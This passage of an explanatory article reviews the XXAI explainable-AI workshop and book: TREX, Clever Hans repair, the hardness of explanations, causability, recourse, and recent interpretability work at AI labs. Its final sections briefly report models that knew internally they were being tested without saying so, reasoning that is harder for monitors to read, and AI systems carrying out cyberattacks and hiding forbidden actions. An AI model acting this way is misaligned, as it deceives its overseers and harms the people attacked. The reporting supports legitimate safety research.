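Here $s$ and $a$ are the current situation and action, $s'$ and $a'$ are the next ones, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The term $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ counts the present visit, and $\gamma$ discounts later ones. The ordinary Q-value rule has the reward in place of $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$. Multiplying every expected visit in *H* by its reward and summing the results therefore gives the Q-value, a consistency the researchers prove. A full table needs an entry for every pair of situation-action combinations, so larger problems require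 an approximation.

The blackjack experiments in the full paper compare a well-trained agent with one that learned from a small, fixed set of recorded games. For each agent, Yau and colleagues check the recorded expectations against a forward simulation of its play. The simulation shows what the agent will do, while the expectations come from what it learned, so a gap between them can point to a fault in the training. The impossibility proof rules out recovering the expected outcome from a finished agent's values, but it doesn't rule out running such simulations.

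"Intended" may be too strong a word for this, because the agent in the example expects to lose more often than it wins but does not aim to lose. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) defines an intention more strictly, as a state of affairs that the agent aims for and commits to. Its method works from observations of an agent's behavior, so the proof in Yau's paper, which appeared at NeurIPS in 2020, does not apply to it.

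### Tracing a prediction to its training examples

*TREX* (Brophy and Lowd, 2020) identifies the training examples that mattered to a random forest's prediction, whereas an attribution identifies the features. Knowing the examples is more useful to someone who suspects that the data contain errors. *TREX* builds on a method for neural networks from *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018), which splits a prediction into a weighted sum with one term for each training example.

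That method relies on gradients, and a forest has none, because its output jumps at each threshold. Brophy and Lowd therefore defined a similarity measure, or kernel, from the structure of the trees. A simple version is the share of trees in which two examples end up in the same leaf. They then trained a second, simpler model on these similarities to imitate the forest:

$$f(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \, k(x_i, x)$$

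Each training example $x_i$ has a learned weight $\alpha_i$, and $k(x_i, x)$ is its similarity to the new case. Suppose a bank's forest approves a loan. One past customer, who repaid, has a weight of 0.5 and shares a leaf with the applicant in 80 of 100 trees, and so contributes 0.4 toward approval. Another customer, who defaulted, has a weight of −0.9 but shares a leaf with the applicant in only 30 trees, and so contributes −0.27.

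In the experiments, the imitation was close to the original forest. When the researchers removed the examples that TREX ranked highest and retrained the forest, its predictions worsened more than when they removed the examples that rival methods ranked highest. This is a good test because it involves the forest itself as well as the imitation.

Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd included TREX in a larger comparison on 22 datasets, published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2023. Their newer method, BoostIn, follows the training of the trees step by step. It did as well as or better than the existing methods and was far faster than the most accurate of them. BoostIn has surpassed TREX for gradient-boosted trees, in which each tree corrects the errors of the previous ones.

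### Finding and removing Clever Hans behavior

Anders and colleagues searched for accidental cues in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labeled photographs. Nobody can inspect a million heatmaps, so they used Spectral Relevance Analysis, which Lapuschkin and colleagues published in 2019. This method computes a heatmap for every image in a class and groups similar ones. If most heatmaps for "carton" highlight a box but one tight group highlights the same spot in each image, a person can look at those images and find, for example, a watermark. Anders and colleagues added a way to rank classes by how clearly such a group stands apart, so that people know which classes to inspect first.

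Their repair, Class-Artifact Compensation, has two main forms. In the first, engineers add the watermark to images of other classes and continue training. It then no longer predicts anything, and the network stops relying on it. The full paper, *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), adds a form that needs no retraining. Engineers estimate the direction $v$ in which the artifact shifts a layer's activations, and insert an extra layer that cancels the shift:

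$$h(a) = a - v\,v^\top(a - \bar a)$$

Here $a$ is the vector of activations for an image, $v$ has length one, and $\bar a$ is the average for images without the artifact. For example, if $a$ is (3, 5), the clean average is (2, 1), and the artifact affects only the second value, then the new activations are (3, 1). The second value is now the same for every image, so it carries no information about the watermark or anything else. The repair therefore does damage if the network also used that direction for something legitimate.

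Both forms significantly reduced the networks' reliance on the artifacts. The researchers also worked with "poisoned" data, in which they had planted an artifact themselves and so knew the right answer. Besides ImageNet, they analyzed a set of face photographs and the ISIC 2019 collection of skin lesion images. Some harmless moles in the ISIC images have colored patches next to them, and a classifier that treats a patch as a sign that a mole is harmless could miss a cancer. A person still has to identify each artifact, so cues that look like ordinary image content may be missed.

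The paper appeared in *Information Fusion* in 2022. In 2024, Dreyer and colleagues, including Anders, reported that the usual way of estimating $v$ tends to give a skewed direction. They proposed a better estimate and a training penalty that makes the network less sensitive to the estimated direction.

### Why small explanations are hard to find

Many heatmap methods are meant, at least implicitly, to pick out the few inputs that decided the answer. Macdonald and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Neural Network Decisions Is Hard*, defined this goal precisely. A set of inputs is relevant if the classifier's score barely changes when those inputs are kept fixed and all the others are replaced with random values. The best explanation is the smallest set that keeps the change below a chosen limit.

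The researchers proved that even approximating the size of that set to within any non-trivial factor is NP-hard for neural networks. So unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient algorithm can guarantee finding a small set whenever one exists. Checking every subset is infeasible, since 1,000 inputs have about 10<sup>23</sup> subsets of size ten.

A heatmap is a shortcut that ranks the inputs one by one, so the user can take as many from the top as needed. This often works, but it can fail when inputs matter only together. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" exactly when two switches are in the same position. Fixing both switches determines the answer, but if only one is fixed, the answer is still equally likely to be yes or no, so a method that tests the switches separately will score both as irrelevant.

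The theorem is about the worst case, and trained networks may be easier than the artificial ones that a hardness proof needs. A user can also check a proposed set of inputs with little computation by filling in the other inputs at random a few thousand times. But the user cannot, in general, be sure that a much smaller set would not have worked. Heuristics therefore remain worth using, but they need to be tested on problems with known answers. Macdonald and colleagues built such a test by turning a logical formula whose decisive inputs they knew into a neural network, then comparing how well different methods highlighted those inputs.

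The underlying complexity results appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021. In 2022, Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta published an optimization method that searches directly for sparse relevance maps. That year, Arenas and colleagues showed that finding the smallest such set is hard even for a single decision tree, which people usually consider easy to understand.

### Who uses the explanations

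Bhatt and colleagues studied people rather than models. In 2019 they had interviewed about fifty people at some thirty organizations and found that most deployed explanations went to the engineers who built the model, for debugging. Few reached the people affected by the model's decisions. The interviews are good evidence of how these organizations worked, but the organizations were not a random sample of companies that use machine learning.

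The XXAI paper is about the follow-up, a one-day meeting that the Partnership on AI held in February 2020. The Partnership is a nonprofit with members from industry, research and civil society. *Multistakeholder Approaches to Explainable Machine Learning* (Andrus, Bhatt and Xiang, 2020) describes the meeting's design. Developers, designers, policymakers and legal experts first discussed what explainability should mean, in groups of five or six. They then split into groups on healthcare, finance, media and social services to work through particular uses.

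Most of the groups' definitions referred to the setting and the people affected, so the organizers doubted that abstract measures of explanation quality would succeed on their own. Participants also wanted explanations to include a measure of the model's uncertainty. The media group noted that explaining automatic misinformation labels could entrench what readers already believed. These are informed opinions, since nobody at the meeting tested an explanation on users. The paper was also presented at the Human Interpretability workshop and at an IJCAI workshop in January 2021.

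Andrus and colleagues complicate the "beyond explaining" topic by pointing out that once people know why a model turned them down, they change their behavior, and the model's training data no longer describe them. Developers may call this gaming the system, but Andrus and colleagues note that decisions are often explained so that people can act on them.

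## The 2022 book and the later course of the agenda

### Seventeen chapters, or eighteen

Springer published *xxAI - Beyond Explainable AI* in 2022 as an open-access book, which the OAPEN library lists at 397 pages. In a preface dated March 2022, the six editors write that a scientific committee helped them select the contributions and that three international experts reviewed each paper. Some of the reviewers may have been involved in the book, since ten of the committee's 28 members wrote chapters and four chapters had at least one editor as a co-author.

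After an editorial, the book has three parts: current methods and challenges, new developments, and interdisciplinary work.

| Part | Subject of the chapter | First author | Known link to the workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview of 17 explanation methods | Holzinger | None |
| 1 | Pitfalls of model-agnostic methods | Molnar | Accepted paper |
| 1 | A dataset for explanations in words | Salewski | None |
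| 2 | A rate-distortion framework for explanations | Kolek | None |
| 2 | Explaining unsupervised models | Montavon | Invited talk |
| 2 | Causal algorithmic recourse | Karimi | Contributed talk |
| 2 | Interpreting image generators | Bolei Zhou | None |
| 2 | Strategy extraction from rewards | Dinu | Hochreiter's invited talk |
| 2 | Reinforcement learning with programs | Bastani | Invited talk |
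| 2 | Interpreting and improving deep models | Singh | None |
| 2 | Training with visual explanations | Bargal | None |
| 2 | Compressing networks with LRP | Becking | None |
| 2 | Identifying whales | Marcos | None |
| 2 | Meteorology and climate science | Mamalakis | None |
| 3 | Legal duties to explain | Hacker | None |
| 3 | Explanation and fairness | Jianlong Zhou | None |
| 3 | Logic and pragmatics of explanation | Tsai | None |

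The editors write that the book combines work from the workshop with "a few other relevant chapters", but they do not say which chapters came from the workshop. Only five chapters match a known talk or paper. Five of the invited speakers are unidentified, and even if each of them contributed a chapter, seven chapters would still have no known link to the workshop.

The editorial summarizes 18 chapters, one more than the table of contents lists. The missing chapter, by Bhatt and colleagues, is about the interview study of who uses explanations. The publisher's identifiers suggest that it was dropped late, since Karimi's chapter is the seventh item in the book, counting the editorial, but its identifier ends in 8. The page numbers around the missing chapter have no gap.

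Much of the book's wider scope comes from chapters with no known link to the workshop. Hacker and Passoth review legal duties to explain AI, from the European Union's data protection regulation to its AI Act, then still a proposal. Zhou, Chen and Holzinger survey how explanations affect people's judgments of fairness. Mamalakis and colleagues cover weather and climate research, where scientists hope to learn something new from a model as well as check it. Tsai and Carroll argue that an accurate and complete explanation can still be inadequate, because it also has to suit its setting.

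CLEVR-X, a dataset by Salewski and colleagues, provides explanations in ordinary language for answers to questions about pictures. It comes closer than any accepted paper to the question-and-answer systems that the organizers had asked for in 2020. Becking and colleagues use LRP to decide how to store a network's weights with fewer bits. This goes "beyond explaining" because the explanation is useful even if nobody looks at it.

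### Causability

The editors also want to extend explainable AI with "causability", which was not one of the three topics in 2020. Holzinger, Langs and colleagues (2019) modeled the word on "usability" in *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine*. In *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2020) judge causability by how effectively, efficiently and satisfyingly an explanation helps a particular user understand causes in a particular setting. (This Müller is Heimo Müller of Graz, not the workshop's organizer.) Explainability, by contrast, is a technical matter of highlighting the parts of a model or its input that contributed to a result. A heatmap that correctly marks the pixels a network relied on could still have low causability if a pathologist could not connect those pixels with a disease.

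Their System Causability Scale consists of ten statements, such as "I found the explanations helped me to understand causality". The user rates each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the score is the sum divided by 50. As an example, a doctor from the Ottawa Hospital used the scale to rate a tool that estimates a patient's ten-year risk of coronary artery disease from seven inputs, including age, smoking and blood pressure. The doctor gave six 5s, one 4 and three 3s, so the score was 43/50, or 0.86.

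The score of 0.86 is on a scale where the minimum is 0.2 and a neutral user would give 0.6. It is also one doctor's opinion of a classic risk model, which illustrates the scale but doesn't validate it. More seriously, the scale measures what users feel they have understood. None of its statements is about whether the explanation matches what the model computed, so a fluent but false explanation could score well.

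### Two thermometers

LRP needs a model with layers, but many other methods need only a model's inputs and outputs. These "model-agnostic" methods work as easily on a random forest as on a neural network, which seems to remove much of the difficulty of extending explainable AI beyond neural networks. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) warn in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* that these methods will produce reasonable-looking results even when something is wrong.

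Some of the pitfalls come from the model: an analyst may interpret one that predicts badly on new data, or use a complex one where a simple one would do. Others come from averaging. In one simulation, a feature raises the outcome by 6 per unit in half the cases and lowers it by 6 per unit in the other half, depending on the value of another feature. A standard plot of its average effect is almost flat, although the feature strongly affects the outcome in every case.

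Dependent features cause a different problem. Permutation importance, a common measure, shuffles one feature's values among the cases and records how much the model's error grows. Suppose two thermometers in a room always agree. They both read 10 degrees on Monday and 20 on Tuesday, and three models estimate the room's temperature from them. Model A copies the first thermometer, model B averages the two, and model C takes three times the first reading minus twice the second. All three are exactly right on both days.

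Swapping the first thermometer's readings between the two days gives Monday readings of 20 and 10, a combination that never occurred. Monday's true temperature was 10 degrees, but model A now estimates 20, model B 15 and model C 40. Tuesday's errors are the same size.

| Model | Error after swapping the first thermometer's readings | After swapping the second's | After swapping both together |
|---|---|---|---|
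| A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| C | 30 | 20 | 10 |

The models agree on every day that could occur, but the first thermometer's importance ranges from 5 to 30. These figures correctly describe the three formulas but mislead anyone who wants to know how much information the thermometer provides.

"Conditional" versions of the measure avoid impossible cases by shuffling a feature only among cases where the other features are alike. Here the second reading determines the first, so there is nothing to shuffle and both thermometers score zero. An analyst could conclude that neither is needed. Molnar and colleagues recommend interpreting dependent features jointly. The last column shows the benefit, since all three models get the same score when both readings are swapped together. However, the analyst has to notice the dependence first, and the usual correlation coefficient can be close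 to zero when two features have a strong but curved relationship, so Molnar and colleagues advise adding at least one measure that detects such relationships.

### Advice that ignores cause and effect

A person turned down by a bank may care more about what to do next than about which features mattered. A counterfactual explanation describes how the person's data would have had to differ for the bank to say yes. Algorithmic recourse means the actions that would reverse the decision. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) shows why turning a counterfactual explanation directly into recourse can go wrong.

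In their example, a bank grants a loan if the applicant's salary plus five times the account balance exceeds $225,000. The applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, which gives

$$75{,}000 + 5 \times 25{,}000 = 200{,}000$$

and leaves a shortfall of $25,000. A conventional counterfactual explanation would suggest either a salary of $100,000, a rise of 33%, or a balance of $30,000, a rise of 20%.

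But suppose that people who are looking for a home save 30% of their salary. The balance is then 0.3 times the salary plus an amount particular to the person, here 25,000 − 22,500 = $2,500. If the salary goes up by $10,000 and that personal amount stays the same, the balance goes up by $3,000, and the new total is

$$85{,}000 + 5 \times 28{,}000 = 225{,}000$$

A raise of just over 13% brings the applicant to the threshold, and one dollar more crosses it. Under the conventional advice, the applicant would need a raise two and a half times as large, because that advice treats the balance as fixed. Knowing that salary and balance are correlated would not be enough to correct the advice, because correlation is symmetric and putting money in the bank does not raise anyone's salary.

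Side effects can also make the advice fail. Karimi and colleagues describe farmers who can choose the altitude of a rice paddy, where every 100 meters lowers the temperature by about 1°C. In an invented example, a model predicts a good yield when the altitude in hundreds of meters plus the temperature in degrees is at least 30. A paddy at 400 meters and 25 degrees scores 29. The counterfactual explanation is "100 meters higher", but at 500 meters the temperature is 24 degrees and the score is still 29.

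The researchers' remedy is to search over actions instead of feature values. A computer works out the consequences of each possible action, then picks the easiest one that reverses the decision. This requires equations for how each feature affects the others, and in practice nobody has them. In the paper that became the workshop's second contributed talk, Karimi and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee recourse without the true equations, so they looked instead for actions that succeed with high probability.

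In the loan example, each extra dollar of salary adds 1 + 5*s* dollars to the total, where *s* is the share that the applicant saves. An applicant who saves 30% needs a raise of $10,000, while one who saves 10% needs about $16,700. If the bank is 95% sure that the applicant saves at least 10%, it can recommend the larger raise with 95% confidence that it will be enough. Because of this uncertainty, the applicant may work for a larger raise than necessary.

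The chapter presents two ways to estimate such probabilities. One averages over many plausible sets of equations for a particular person, assuming that unexplained variation enters them as simple added noise. The other drops that assumption and estimates what happens to similar people who take the action. Both need someone to specify which features affect which. In experiments on synthetic and partly synthetic loan data, relying on a single best guess of the equations often led to advice that failed or required more effort than necessary.

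A later objection is to the goal of changing the decision alone. The applicant could borrow $5,000 from a relative the day before applying, which would bring the balance to $30,000 without making repayment more likely. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022), co-written by Moritz Grosse-Wentrup, a co-author of the pitfalls chapter, describes advice of this kind as a recommendation to fool the predictor. It therefore requires that an action improve the person's real situation as well as the decision. This protects the bank, and also the applicant if the loan would have ended in default, but it rules out some easier ways to get approved. Research on recourse continues with *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026), which is about tailoring recourse to individuals and cites both of the papers behind Karimi's chapter.

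### A tutorial and another workshop

While the book was in preparation, Samek reused the workshop's name for a CVPR tutorial talk on 20 June 2021, "XXAI: eXtending XAI towards Actionable Interpretability". The new subtitle was narrower than the workshop's. Samek touched on other kinds of models, but most of the examples showed ways to use explanations: finding and repairing Clever Hans predictors, guiding the training of a classifier that has few training samples, and pruning a network without retraining, using only ten images per class. According to Samek's slides, explanations are good if they bring "some additional (measurable) advantage".

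This test is useful for engineers, who can measure accuracy before and after a repair. It is harder to apply to the rejected borrower, whose benefit may take years to appear and is not a better model.

A month later, ICML hosted *Theoretic Foundation, Criticism, and Application Trend of Explainable AI* (2021), a workshop on the theory that the XXAI organizers had said was lacking. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2021) edited the proceedings, and none of the eight editors was an XXAI organizer. In their abstract for ICML, the new workshop's organizers complained that XAI had no theoretical definition, that even individual explanation tasks lacked a widely used formulation, and that nobody had settled how to check whether an explanation is correct.

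The two events had links, but these do not make one the successor of the other. Müller, Samek and Montavon (2021) gave an invited talk, *Toward Explainable AI*, at the new workshop. The XXAI book's editors later cited a paper from that workshop, by Hoffmann and colleagues, among the work that had exposed weaknesses in popular explanation methods.

### The three extensions in 2025 and 2026

Explanations for reinforcement learning agents have improved, but some of the newest are still heatmaps. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2025) presents VisionMask, a network that learns to draw a separate map for each possible action. If the agent sees only the pixels on the map for "jump", it should jump. If it sees only those on the map for "turn left", it should become less likely to jump, and if it sees only the irrelevant pixels, it should have no preference. In tests on six environments, VisionMask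 was more faithful to the agents' decisions than five other methods, and it helped participants in a study understand the agents. Each map explains one moment, whereas Hochreiter and Yau tried to explain how an action relates to what happens many steps later.

Large language models are now the most widely used models that are not plain classifiers. They write one word or word fragment at a time, and each choice has a score from which LRP can start. In 2024, the AttnLRP method adapted LRP to the attention computations in these models. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) reported in *Circuits Updates* a different use of LRP at the AI company Anthropic. Their "J++ lens" reads out concepts that a model represents in its intermediate layers before they appear in the text.

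The lens relies on Jacobians, tables of how much each output of a computation changes when each input changes slightly. An earlier version averaged these over many positions in a text, some of which contributed mostly noise. The new version sorts the model's internal states into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each cluster and largely discards the clusters that give poor readings. It also uses LRP in the backward pass that computes the Jacobians, an improvement borrowed from another recent method. Ayonrinde and Lindsey found in their tests that the new lens identified the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than its predecessors did, but they ask readers to treat the result like preliminary findings shared by a colleague at a lab meeting. The work is good evidence that LRP is still useful eleven years after its invention, but it has no documented connection to the workshop.

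The clearest move beyond heatmaps is toward written explanations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. The first turns an activation (the list of numbers that represents the model's internal state at some point) into a written description, and the second reconstructs the activation from that description. Training aims to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original, which works only if the description carries information about the activation.

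The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. A sentence could contain a false detail and still help the second model reconstruct the numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with independent methods. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped auditors diagnose several safety problems. They also revealed cases in which the model's internal state indicated that it was being tested, but its written output did not mention this. On a benchmark where AI agents must find what is wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, agents with access to the descriptions did better than those without.

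Such audits also go "beyond explaining", and Anthropic has since moved more of its research in that direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team had long focused mainly on fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components, but over the previous year had turned to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

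One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less dependable way to catch problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to hide forbidden actions. Investigators need to find out what led to such behavior, and the written record may not show this.

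*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier, from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where the team could measure progress. Both changes resemble Samek's test of a measurable advantage. But the two teams reached this approach through their own long-term projects, and Lindsey attributes Anthropic's change to what recent models can do and have done, not to earlier work in XAI. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.
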